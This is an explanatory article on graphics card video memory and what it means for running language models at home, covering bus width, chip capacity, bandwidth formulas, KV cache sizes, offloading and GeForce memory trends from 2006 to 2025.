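# Video memory limits on consumer graphics cards and what they mean for running AI models at home

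## What video memory is and what sets its size

Video memory, or VRAM, is the fast memory on a computer's graphics card. Makers put it there for games and other graphics work, but it now often determines which AI language models a person can run at home, because a model runs well only if its stored numbers fit in VRAM. Most cards for home computers have between 8 and 32 gigabytes (GB), and the owner cannot add more. The amount on a card depends on a few design decisions and can be calculated by hand.

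### The card and the computer around it

A graphics card is a circuit board with its own processor, the GPU (graphics processing unit), and memory chips close around it. The computer's main processor, the CPU, does a few things at once, each very quickly, while a GPU does thousands of simple calculations in parallel. This suits both drawing images and running language models, which largely involves multiplying big tables of numbers together. NVIDIA makes the GPUs on most of the cards people buy to run language models, including the RTX 50 series, on sale since 2025.

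The GPU chip itself has a very small, very fast memory called the cache. NVIDIA lists 96 MB of level-2 cache for the RTX 5090, the top consumer card in its series, compared with 32 GB of VRAM on the board. System RAM, the computer's main memory, is separate from the card and is usually larger than VRAM but much slower.

The card has to use PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express), the standard connection between a computer's main board and the parts that plug into it, to reach system RAM. The RTX 5090 uses fifth-generation PCIe, which moves about 64 GB per second in each direction at its full width of sixteen lanes. The card's GPU can read its own VRAM at up to 1,792 GB per second, 28 times as fast. This rate is the card's memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second a processor can read from its memory.

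When a game's data doesn't fit in VRAM, the GPU sometimes needs data that is in neither its cache nor VRAM. The computer then has to copy that data from system RAM, and the GPU stalls that piece of work until the copy arrives. When the hardware site TechSpot ran *Hogwarts Legacy* on a 12 GB card at 4K resolution with every ray-tracing option at its maximum, memory use peaked at 13.9 GB, and the pauses made the game essentially unplayable. Players can avoid this by lowering the texture quality. People who run language models can do something roughly equivalent called quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits.

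Game consoles and some computers instead have unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share.

### What a language model keeps in memory

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called parameters, or weights. The model learned these values in training, and they determine its behaviour. Model makers count parameters in billions and often put the count in the model's name. NVIDIA's *GPU Memory Essentials for AI Performance* gives the example of GPT-3 175B, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The file's size is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up, so 7 billion parameters at two bytes each make 14 GB.

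The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word. To write each token, the GPU passes the text so far through the whole model, fetching the parameters from memory and multiplying by them. A 200-word answer is roughly 270 tokens, so the GPU has to read a 14 GB model about 270 times, or close to 4,000 GB in total. The cache does not help much, since its 96 MB can hold less than one percent of the model.

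In mixture-of-experts models, each token uses only a small part of the parameters. This reduces the amount of data read per token, but the next token may need a different part, so all the parameters must still be stored somewhere accessible.

### Counting the chips

The VRAM on consumer cards consists of memory chips of a type called GDDR (graphics double data rate), and the RTX 50 cards use its seventh version, GDDR7. The memory bus carries data between these chips and the GPU, and its width in bits is the number of data wires it has. Each chip uses 32 of these wires, according to Micron, a manufacturer of both GDDR6 and GDDR7. The GPU's memory controllers are also 32 bits wide. NVIDIA's largest consumer chip, the GB202, has sixteen of them, which makes a 512-bit bus.

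So the bus width fixes how many chips the GPU can talk to, and the capacity of the card is

capacity = (bus width ÷ 32) × GB per chip, doubled if there are chips on both sides of the board.

Memory makers quote chip sizes in gigabits (Gb), which are easy to mistake for gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so a 16 Gb chip holds 2 GB and a 24 Gb chip holds 3 GB.

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5060 Family* page lists a 128-bit bus and 8 GB of memory for the RTX 5060. A bus that wide has room for four 2 GB chips, which make up the 8 GB. The RTX 5090's bus is four times as wide, so it has sixteen 2 GB chips, or 32 GB.

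The same NVIDIA page lists the RTX 5060 Ti, also with a 128-bit bus, in 8 GB and 16 GB versions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5060 Ti 16GB review*, the larger one has eight 2 GB chips, four on the front of the board and four on the back, an arrangement engineers call a clamshell. The GPU has no more memory wires than in the 8 GB version, so each front chip shares its 32 wires with the chip behind it, and each uses 16. *JEDEC Publishes GDDR7 Memory Spec* (Smith and Shilov, 2024) explains that the industry standard divides a GDDR7 chip's 32 wires into four channels of 8, only two of which are active on each chip in clamshell mode.

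NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a card for professional workstations, has the same GB202 chip and 512-bit bus as the RTX 5090, but with 3 GB memory chips on both sides of the board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close* reports 48 GB per side, which matches the 96 GB total on NVIDIA's specification sheet.

| Card | Bus width | Chips | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 128-bit | 4 × 2 GB | 8 GB | 448 GB/s |
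| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | 128-bit | 8 × 2 GB, both sides | 16 GB | 448 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 512-bit | 16 × 2 GB | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 512-bit | 32 × 3 GB, both sides | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s |

The rule also holds for less typical cards. The RTX 6000D is a cut-down RTX PRO 6000 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* reports that only 28 of the 32 chip positions on its board are filled, and that it has a 448-bit bus. Dividing 448 by 32 gives 14, and 14 chips of 3 GB on each of two sides make 84 GB. The laptop version of the RTX 5090 has a 256-bit bus and 3 GB chips, which gives 24 GB.

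### What the maker can change

A company can add memory to a card by using denser chips, putting chips on the back of the board too, or widening the bus. Denser chips are the easiest option, if they exist. Smith and Shilov note that the GDDR7 standard allows chips of up to 64 Gb, or 8 GB, and calculate that a 384-bit card with such chips on both sides could hold 192 GB. But the RTX 50 cards and their professional counterparts use chips of 2 and 3 GB.

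This is why capacities come in steps. With 2 GB and 3 GB chips, a 128-bit card can have 8, 12, 16 or 24 GB, and nothing in between unless the maker mixes chip sizes. In its review of the RTX 5060 Ti, Tom's Hardware wished NVIDIA had used four 3 GB chips on one side of the board, for 12 GB, and guessed that those chips were still in short supply.

Widening the bus is the expensive way to add memory, because it requires a different GPU. Every extra 32 bits needs another controller on the GPU, another memory chip, and more wiring on the board. NVIDIA's 192-bit GB205 chip measures 263 square millimetres, the 256-bit GB203 measures 378, and the 512-bit GB202 measures 750. The wider bus accounts for only part of the difference, since the bigger chips also have many more computing cores. Still, a buyer who wants a wide bus on a consumer card has to pay for a large chip.

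The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and the RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB, although both use the same GPU design, the GB202. The difference comes from which memory chips NVIDIA fitted and whether it mounted them on one or both sides of the circuit board.

### Bandwidth

The second formula gives the speed:

bandwidth in GB per second = bus width × data rate ÷ 8

Here the data rate is the number of gigabits that each wire carries per second (Gbps), and dividing by eight turns bits into bytes. The RTX 5060 and the RTX 5090 both run their memory at 28 Gbps, which gives 128 × 28 ÷ 8 = 448 GB/s for the RTX 5060 and 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s for the RTX 5090. AMD's Radeon RX 9070 has a 256-bit bus and older GDDR6 memory at 20 Gbps, so the same formula gives 640 GB/s, the figure in Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. These are theoretical peaks, and real programs get somewhat less.

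NVIDIA's paper on its professional cards lists the memory bandwidth of an earlier model, the RTX 6000 Ada, as 1,008 GB/s in one table and 960 GB/s in another. Both tables give the card a 384-bit bus and a data rate of 20 Gbps. Since 384 × 20 ÷ 8 is 960, the 1,008 figure is a misprint.

GDDR7 is faster than GDDR6 partly because each signal carries more data. GDDR6 uses two voltage levels, so each signal carries one bit. GDDR7 uses three levels and carries three bits in every two signals, or 50% more data at the same clock speed. By comparison, an ordinary desktop with two channels of DDR5 system RAM has a 128-bit bus, as wide as the RTX 5060's, but reaches only 96 GB/s at a typical 6 Gbps per wire.

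The data rate appears only in the second formula, so faster memory doesn't add capacity. Adding memory chips to the back of the board doubles the capacity but doesn't change the speed, because the number of wires stays the same. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5060 Ti 16GB Review* (2025) lists 448 GB/s for the RTX 5060 Ti without distinguishing the 8 GB version from the 16 GB one. The 16 GB card can hold a language model twice as large, but it takes twice as long to read all of it.

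As the two formulas show, a card can have a narrower bus than an older one and still match its specified bandwidth and capacity. NVIDIA's RTX 3070, from 2020, had a 256-bit bus at 14 Gbps. The RTX 5060 has a bus half as wide at twice the rate, with the same 448 GB/s of bandwidth and 8 GB of memory.

### Why a buyer cannot add more

System RAM in most desktop computers comes on removable sticks, and adding more takes a few minutes. With VRAM, the factory solders the chips directly to the graphics card's board instead of using sockets. A GDDR7 chip is a flat package of 12 by 14 millimetres that attaches through 266 tiny balls of solder on its underside.

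Video memory chips are soldered down right next to the GPU mostly for speed. At 28 Gbps a single signal lasts well under a ten-billionth of a second, and every extra centimetre of wire and every metal contact weakens or distorts it. A socket would lengthen the path and add contacts, so the memory would have to run slower.

Graphics cards usually have no room for extra memory chips. On a card like the RTX 5060, the four chips already use all 128 data wires, and a clamshell layout needs a board with places for chips on the back. Specialist workshops can solder denser chips onto some cards in place of the originals, but this takes special equipment and firmware that matches the new memory. For nearly everyone, the amount of memory is fixed when they buy the card.

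### GDDR and HBM

The GPUs that AI companies run in data centres mostly use a different kind of memory, HBM (high-bandwidth memory). HBM consists of stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the GPU in the same package, rather than single chips spread around the board. The short distance lets designers use a very large number of wires. A stack of HBM3E, a recent version, has 1,024 wires, compared with 32 for a GDDR7 chip.

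Micron's HBM3E stacks hold 24 or 36 GB and deliver more than 1,200 GB per second each. Each wire runs at a little over 9 Gbps, about a third of the rate on an RTX 5090, so a stack's bandwidth advantage over a GDDR7 chip comes entirely from having more wires. One 36 GB stack holds more than all sixteen memory chips on the RTX 5090 and has about two thirds of their combined bandwidth, in a footprint smaller than a single GDDR7 chip. Data-centre GPUs use several stacks, and eight 36 GB stacks provide 288 GB.

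HBM is faster than GDDR but costs more, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The paper dates NVIDIA's move to HBM in its data-centre line to 2016. NVIDIA's desktop and workstation cards, including the 96 GB RTX PRO 6000, still use GDDR. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make both kinds, so gaming cards and data-centre GPUs depend on the same three suppliers.

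## Why memory usually runs out before computing speed

A graphics card limits a language model by how much its VRAM can hold, how fast the GPU can read that VRAM, and how many calculations the GPU can do per second. When one person is chatting with a model, they usually reach the capacity limit first, then the bandwidth limit, and the computing speed limit well after both. A buyer can check this order using the model's published dimensions and the card's specification sheet.

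### The weights

The weights are usually the largest thing a card has to hold. Model makers mostly publish them at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, and quantization brings that down to 8 bits, 4 bits or something in between. Multiplying parameters by bytes, as before, gives these sizes:

| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
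| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

A 70-billion-parameter model is too big for the 32 GB RTX 5090 at any of these precisions. A 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would fill the card and leave no room for anything else, so in practice it needs to be nearer 4 bits.

Published file sizes mostly match the table. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) gives total file sizes of 16.1 GB at 16 bits and 8.0 GB at 8 bits for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

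Files called "4-bit" tend to be larger than 4 bits per weight would make them, because the popular formats keep some of the numbers at higher precision. One common format, Q4_K_M, uses about 4.89 bits per weight, according to a guide on the documentation site Mintlify. In that format, Llama 3.1 8B takes 4.9 GB and the 70-billion-parameter version takes 43.1 GB, about 8 GB more than the table's figure.

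Memory chips come in powers of two, so a "32 GB" card holds 32 gibibytes (GiB), or 34.4 billion bytes. File sizes usually count a gigabyte as one billion bytes. The difference is about 7%, which occasionally determines whether a model fits.

### The KV cache

A model also needs room for a record of the text it is working on. In each of its layers, the model calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To write a new token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones, works out which of them matter, and combines their values accordingly. This operation is called attention. The keys and values of old tokens don't change, so the software stores them instead of recalculating them at every step, and this store is the KV cache. Its size is

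KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 is there because each token has a key and a value. Heads are separate attention calculations that run side by side within a layer, and the head size is the length of one head's key or value.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and its key-value cache normally uses 16-bit (2-byte) numbers. Storing a key and a value for each token therefore takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A full context of 128K (131,072) tokens needs 16 GiB, which Patel and Singh (2026) list as 17.2 GB in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

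At its full context length, this model's cache is larger than its 16-bit weights. Together they take 33.3 GB (31 GiB), which nearly fills an RTX 5090. The same model runs on an 8 GB card at 4 bits with a short conversation.

The number of key-value heads makes a big difference to memory use. Llama 2 7B, an older model of similar size, has 32, while Llama 3.1 has 8. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 2 7B would need 68.7 GB for 128K tokens, four times as much as Llama 3.1, although it can't handle texts that long. Llama 3.1 needs less because, like other newer models, it lets several heads share one set of keys and values.

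Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, has calculated the cache per token for many current models, and it varies widely. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B adds 144 KiB per token, slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B because it has more layers (36). DeepSeek V4-Pro, a far larger model, adds only about 9.6 KiB because it compresses groups of tokens into single entries. Google's Gemma 4 31B would add 850 KiB if every layer kept every token, but 50 of its 60 layers keep only the most recent ones. A model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much memory it needs for long texts.

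Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 128, so each token takes 256 KiB of cache. At 4.89 bits per weight, its weights take about 20 GB. A 24 GB card, which holds 25.8 billion bytes, can fit the weights and 16,000 tokens of cache (4.3 GB), with about 1.5 GB left over. At 32,000 tokens, the cache grows to 8.6 GB and the total no longer fits. An RTX 5090 could hold the same model with roughly 50,000 tokens.

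### Working space

The software also needs memory for intermediate results and its own buffers. The amount depends on the program, so no simple formula gives it.

The memory a model uses beyond its weights and cache can be small. Apple, whose laptops have unified memory, measured 17.46 GB for Qwen3 8B at 16 bits with a prompt of 4,096 tokens. The weights take 16.4 GB and the cache should take about 0.6 GB, which leaves about half a gigabyte for everything else.

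A model can use much more memory than its weights and cache should need. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B on a 24 GB data-centre card with 8,192 tokens of text. The weights and cache should have taken 15.7 GB, but memory use peaked at 23.2 GB. The test used research software, and home users mostly run programs that are more careful with memory.

NVIDIA suggests a much rougher estimate, which is twice the size of the weights. By that rule, a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs 28 GB. NVIDIA says the doubling covers "optimizer states and other overhead", but optimizer states exist only during training. For running a model, the rule overestimates memory use at short contexts, as Apple's measurement shows, and can underestimate it at very long ones because it doesn't include the length of the text.

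Many phones and entry-level graphics cards have 8 GB of memory, and a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would use all of it. Sood and Savelka therefore put the practical limit for these devices at about 3 billion parameters, which leaves room for the operating system, the cache and the intermediate results.

### How fast a card can write

Reading the prompt and writing the answer put very different loads on a GPU. In the first phase, prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. With a dense model, one that uses all of its parameters for every token, each of those steps means reading all the weights again, which sets a ceiling:

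tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

A dense model with 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes 16 GB. The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB per second, so reading all the weights once takes 8.9 milliseconds. It has to do this for each token, so it can generate at most 112 tokens per second.

The calculations for each token take much less time than reading the model's parameters from memory. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 64 billion operations for a model with 32 billion parameters. NVIDIA lists the RTX 5090 at 104.8 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores, and at 419 trillion on its tensor cores, which are built for multiplying tables of numbers. The arithmetic for one token therefore takes about 0.6 milliseconds on the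 general-purpose cores, or 0.15 on the tensor cores. Even the slower time is only about 7% of the time it takes to read the parameters.

Bi and colleagues express the same comparison as operations per byte. Writing text needs one operation for each byte read when the model's weights are stored at 16 bits, and four when they are stored at 4 bits. The RTX 5090's general-purpose cores can do 58 operations in the time the card takes to read one byte. Bi and colleagues found ratios between about 9 and 38 for five smaller devices, from a Raspberry Pi 5 to an RTX 3090, so the mismatch isn't limited to expensive cards.

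Quantization shrinks the model, so it takes up less memory and the GPU can read it faster. The GPU also has to read the KV cache for every token, so generation slows as the cache grows. On an RTX 5090, Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits can generate at most about 450 tokens per second when the text is short. With a full cache of 17.2 GB on top of the 4 GB of weights, the maximum drops to about 85.

### Which limit comes first

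Suppose a user is happy with 10 tokens (seven or eight words) per second, which is faster than most people read. The GPU then has 100 milliseconds for each token. In that time, the RTX 5090 can read 179 GB from its memory, and its general-purpose cores can do enough arithmetic for a dense model with about 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, that model would take up 2,600 GB, but the card has only 32 GB of memory.

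By this calculation, the card's bandwidth would allow a model more than five times as large as its memory can hold, and its computing speed would allow one about 80 times as large. Real programs reach only part of the peak bandwidth, but even at a third of it the card could read 60 GB in the time allowed, nearly twice what it can store.

Computing speed has been growing faster than memory for years. In NVIDIA's comparison of three of its top consumer cards, peak computing speed rose by a factor of 2.9 from the RTX 3090 of 2020 to the RTX 5090, while memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 1.9 and memory capacity by a factor of 1.3. Patel and Singh found a similar gap in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, with computing speed growing about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold between the A100 and the B200.

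### How close real programs come

Measured speeds fall below the ceiling given by the bandwidth formula. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports a test of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on an RTX 3090. The model's 1.48 billion parameters take up 2.96 GB at 16 bits, so the card's 936 GB/s of bandwidth allows at most 316 passes per second. The test reached 200, or 63% of that.

Chen ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA data-centre cards, one user at a time, and timed each token. With Qwen2.5-7B and 2,048 tokens of text, the program used a smaller share of peak bandwidth on each faster card.

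| Card | Peak bandwidth | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 72% |
| A100 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 27% |

The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth, but it generated tokens only about four times as fast. Chen attributes this to the CPU. A GPU runs a model as a series of many small programs called kernels, and the CPU has to start each one, which takes about the same time whichever GPU is attached. This delay is a large part of the total time on a fast card but is hardly noticeable on a slow one, which spends much longer reading memory.

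Chen tested the explanation with CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a series of kernels once and then replays it without involving the CPU for each kernel. This made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, which fits the explanation. But a 26% gain raises the H100's bandwidth use only from 27% to about 34%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

The RTX 5090's bandwidth lies between that of the L40S and the A100. With similar software, it might use between a third and two thirds of its peak bandwidth and generate roughly 35 to 75 tokens per second with the 32-billion-parameter model above, which is still a comfortable speed.

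### When part of the model doesn't fit

If a model is too large for VRAM, programs can keep part of it in system RAM (offloading). This usually works, but the model runs slowly.

A 70-billion-parameter model at a little over 4 bits per parameter takes up about 40 GB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of VRAM with 1,008 GB/s of bandwidth. Even if all 24 GB could hold weights, the remaining 16 GB would have to stay in system RAM, which a typical desktop reads at about 80 GB/s. For each token, reading the weights in VRAM would take 24 ÷ 1,008 = 0.024 seconds, and reading the rest would take 16 ÷ 80 = 0.2 seconds. The total is 0.224 seconds per token, or about 4.5 tokens per second. A card with the same bandwidth and enough memory for the whole model could reach 25 tokens per second.

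The part in system RAM is 40% of the model, but takes up nearly 90% of the time. A faster GPU would barely help, since even if it read its own 24 GB instantly, the computer would write only 5 tokens per second. Smaller overflows are costly as well:

| Model size | Left in system RAM | Speed ceiling | Ceiling if it all fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | none | 42 tokens/s | 42 tokens/s |
| 26 GB | 2 GB | 20 tokens/s | 39 tokens/s |
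| 32 GB | 8 GB | 8 tokens/s | 32 tokens/s |
| 40 GB | 16 GB | 4.5 tokens/s | 25 tokens/s |

Exceeding a 24 GB card's VRAM by 2 GB cuts the speed in half. The KV cache and working space also take up VRAM, so even models somewhat smaller than 24 GB can overflow it.

These figures assume that the CPU does the calculations for the part of the model in system RAM. If the GPU did them instead, those weights would have to be sent to it over the PCIe connection for every token. The RTX 4090's fourth-generation PCIe connection moves about 32 GB per second, so sending 16 GB would take half a second and the speed would drop to about 2 tokens per second.

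People who run models at home pay close attention to whether a model fits in video memory, because a card with just enough memory can produce answers several times faster than one with slightly too little, even if the two GPUs calculate equally fast.

### Long texts on three generations of cards

Most measurements of GPUs running language models concern servers with many users. Dürrmeier and Lerner (2026), in *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts*, studied one person running a model on their own machine. They consider memory capacity the main limit for such a user, because the model and its cache may not fit on one GPU, but they set that limit aside to see what else slows a card down.

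A language model is a stack of nearly identical layers, called decoder blocks, so researchers could test large models on old cards by running one block at a time. A single block fits on a card too small for the whole model, and it behaves like the others. The researchers used texts of up to a million tokens and recorded how long each kernel (a program that runs on the card) took and how much of the card's bandwidth and computing speed it used.

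The cards were three top NVIDIA workstation models from successive generations: the Quadro RTX 6000 with 24 GB, the RTX 6000 Ada with 48 GB and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell with 96 GB. Dürrmeier and Lerner ran Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on all three cards. They also paired each of three OpenAI models with the card of its time: GPT-2 with the oldest, GPT-3 with the middle one and gpt-oss-120b with the newest.

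Attention takes a larger share of the time as the text gets longer, because it has to go through the whole KV cache for each new token, while the rest of the block does the same amount of work per token at any length. For gpt-oss-120b, attention accounted for half the time at 8,000 tokens and over 90% at several hundred thousand.

Newer cards have sped up other computation more than attention over long texts, which needed it more. Outside attention, each generation was 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast as the one before, and the newest card was up to three times as fast as the oldest. For attention over the longest texts, the Blackwell card was only about 12% faster than the Ada card with the two smaller Qwen3 models and 32% faster with the largest, although it has nearly twice the bandwidth.

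They also found that the cards had capacity to spare. With 131,072 tokens of text, some kernels used nearly all the available bandwidth, but the average was just under 40% and fell slightly with each new generation. The cards used much less of their computing speed, with a peak of around 30% on the oldest card and an average under 5% on the Ada card. In attention alone, at long contexts, the two older cards used nearly all their bandwidth with Qwen3 8B, while the Blackwell card used 21%.

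Dürrmeier and Lerner blame the software. With a single user and a fixed number of heads, the standard attention kernel doesn't split the work into enough parallel pieces to keep a large GPU busy. Their results fit this explanation: the Blackwell card had a larger lead on the 32-billion-parameter model, which has twice as many query heads as the smaller ones. They recommend dividing the KV cache into segments that the GPU can process at the same time. A method for this already exists, but users have to know about it and switch it on.

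They also found that newer models need more kernels per block (21 for gpt-oss-120b against 13 for GPT-2), and that the compiler, which turns the model into GPU programs, merged few of them. Each kernel has to finish before the next one starts, so the GPU keeps stopping and starting its memory reads. Threads within the attention kernel spent much of their time waiting for each other. None of the kernels used the Blackwell card's unit for moving data in the background. These delays may account for part of the gap that Chen's experiment left unexplained.

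Even in this design, a single block of Qwen3-32B no longer fitted on the 24 GB card at a million tokens. The cache for one layer is only about 4.3 GB at that length, but the software copies each shared key and value once for every query head that uses it. With 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, the copies would take about 34 GB, which is probably why the block did not fit.

The study has limits for a home user. It tested PyTorch, the standard research toolkit, rather than llama.cpp, a free program that Dürrmeier and Lerner say was designed around the single user. Programs written for one user may waste less. They also concede that one block isn't a complete system, but argue that a complete system can't avoid whatever its blocks do. The Blackwell card uses the same GPU design as the RTX 5090, so the hardware findings probably apply to that card too.

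If they are right, part of the slowdown on long texts comes from software, which someone could fix without new hardware. Better software can't add VRAM, but they suggest that a card could handle texts that don't fit by moving its KV cache in and out during attention, when the memory connection is partly idle.

### When computing speed is the limit

When the GPU can use each weight many times after reading it once, the arithmetic grows while the reading stays about the same, so computing speed can become the limit.

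Home users most often run into the limit on computing speed with long prompts. During prefill, the GPU reads the weights and applies them to all the prompt's tokens at once. For an 8,000-token prompt and a 32-billion-parameter model, that is about 512 trillion operations. They take the RTX 5090 at least 1.2 seconds on its tensor cores, or nearly 5 seconds on its general-purpose cores, while reading the weights once takes 9 milliseconds. The user sees this as a pause before the first word appears. Bi and colleagues found the same pattern on an Apple laptop, where tasks with a long input and a short answer came closest to the chip's computing limit. Reducing the weights to 4 bits made a big difference to tasks with a short prompt and a long answer, but much less to tasks with long prompts.

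Apple compared two 14-inch MacBook Pros with 24 GB of memory each, one with its M4 chip and one with the newer M5. The M5 has new units for multiplying matrices, but its memory bandwidth is only 28% higher (153 GB/s against 120 GB/s). With a 4,096-token prompt, across six models, the M5 produced the first token of its answer 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast, but the following tokens only 19% to 27% faster, in line with the increase in bandwidth.

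Generating images depends on computing speed too. An image model repeatedly processes the whole picture, using each weight it reads on thousands of small patches. In Apple's test, the M5 was 3.8 times as fast as the M4 at generating a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image with FLUX-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model. Video models need even more arithmetic because they process many frames together. Image and video models also have to fit in memory, so a buyer who mainly wants to generate pictures or video needs both a fast chip and plenty of memory.

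Training also requires a lot of arithmetic because the GPU processes large batches of text at once. It needs more memory than running the same model because the optimizer, which adjusts the weights, stores extra numbers for each weight. Someone training a model at home can easily run short of both memory and computing speed.

The last case is a server with many users. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on an A100. Memory bandwidth limits a single conversation to about 145 tokens per second, while the chip could compute roughly 10,000. If the operator promises each user one token every 100 milliseconds, a GPU with a single user is idle over 90% of the time. Operators therefore batch many conversations, so that one read of the weights produces a token for every user in the batch.

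With enough users and long enough prompts, computing speed becomes the main constraint. The cloud data company Snowflake tested Llama 3.1 8B on a single H100 with inputs of about 4,000 tokens. Heavy compression of the KV cache raised total throughput from 18,300 to 19,800 tokens per second, while SwiftKV, Snowflake's method for reducing computation, raised it to 25,200. Even then, memory matters because each conversation has its own KV cache and the GPU has to read each one separately, as Patel and Singh point out.

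## 2006 to 2025: how card memory grew, and why ordinary cards levelled off

In November 2006 NVIDIA released the GeForce 8800 GTX, a $599 card with 768 MB of memory. In January 2025 it released the RTX 5090 with 32 GB, about 43 times as much. Cheaper cards gained far less over the second half of that period. The GTX 1060, a popular mid-priced card from 2016, had 6 GB, and its 2025 counterpart, the RTX 5060, has 8 GB.

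NVIDIA's model names make it possible to follow one kind of card through the generations. In "RTX 5060", the 50 is the series and the 60 is the class. Cards in the 60 class cost roughly $200 to $400, and those in the 70 and 80 classes cost more. Most series also have a flagship above the 80 class. The names are only a rough guide, because NVIDIA can give any chip any number. TechSpot found that the RTX 5060 has 18% as many computing cores as its series' flagship, compared with an average of 36% for earlier 60-class cards, and argues that it is a 50-class card with a 60-class name and price.

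### GeForce memory by generation

The table gives the memory each card had at launch. The last column lists the top single-GPU gaming card from AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor, at about the same time.

| GeForce series | Flagship | 80 class | 70 class | 60 class | Radeon flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (2006) | 8800 GTX, 768 MB | same card | – | 256 MB | HD 2900 XT, 512 MB |
| 200 (2008) | GTX 280, 1 GB | same card | – | 896 MB | HD 4870, 512 MB |
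| 400 and 500 (2010) | GTX 480 and 580, 1.5 GB | same cards | 1.25 GB | 1 GB | HD 6970, 2 GB |
| 600 (2012) | GTX 680, 2 GB | same card | 2 GB | 2 GB | HD 7970, 3 GB |
| 700 (2013) | GTX Titan, 6 GB | 3 GB | 2 GB | 2 GB | R9 290X, 4 GB |
| 900 (2014) | GTX Titan X, 12 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB | R9 Fury X, 4 GB |
| 10 (2016) | Titan X, 12 GB | 8 GB | 8 GB | 6 GB | RX Vega 64, 8 GB |
| 20 (2018) | RTX 2080 Ti, 11 GB | 8 GB | 8 GB | 6 GB | Radeon VII, 16 GB |
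| 30 (2020) | RTX 3090, 24 GB | 10 GB | 8 GB | 12 GB | RX 6900 XT, 16 GB |
| 40 (2022) | RTX 4090, 24 GB | 16 GB | 12 GB | 8 GB | RX 7900 XTX, 24 GB |
| 50 (2025) | RTX 5090, 32 GB | 16 GB | 12 GB | 8 GB | RX 9070 XT, 16 GB |

The GeForce figures from the 20 series onward match NVIDIA's *Compare GeForce Graphics Cards*, and those for the 700 to 10 series match TechSpot's survey of NVIDIA's line-ups since 2013. The two oldest series don't fit the classes neatly, so the table lists the 8600 GTS and the GTX 260 as 60-class cards and leaves their 70-class entries blank.

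Until 2012 the 80-class card was the flagship. In 2013 the GTX Titan took that place, with twice the memory of the GTX 780 and a price of $1,000. Since then, NVIDIA has often given the flagship much more memory than the card below it, even when the two were nearly the same speed. The RTX 3080 Ti had 10,240 cores and 12 GB of memory, while the RTX 3090 had 10,496 cores and 24 GB.

The choice of flagship is partly a matter of judgement. TechSpot treats the RTX 2080 Ti as the flagship of the 20 series, because few people considered the $2,499 Titan RTX a sensible purchase. The Titan RTX gave home users 24 GB in 2018, and no single GeForce card offered more until 2025.

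A doubling time makes it easier to compare growth over different periods:

doubling time = years between two cards ÷ log₂(new memory ÷ old memory)

The RTX 5090 has 5.33 times the memory of the GTX Titan, which is 2.4 doublings. The cards came out 11.9 years apart, so each doubling took 4.9 years on average.

| From | To | Memory | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX (2006) | GTX Titan (2013) | 768 MB to 6 GB | 2.1 |
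| GTX Titan (2013) | RTX 5090 (2025) | 6 GB to 32 GB | 4.9 |
| GTX Titan X (2015) | RTX 5090 (2025) | 12 GB to 32 GB | 7.0 |
| 8600 GTS (2007) | GTX 1060 (2016) | 256 MB to 6 GB | 2.0 |
| GTX 1070 (2016) | RTX 5070 (2025) | 8 GB to 12 GB | 15 |
| GTX 1060 (2016) | RTX 5060 (2025) | 6 GB to 8 GB | 21 |

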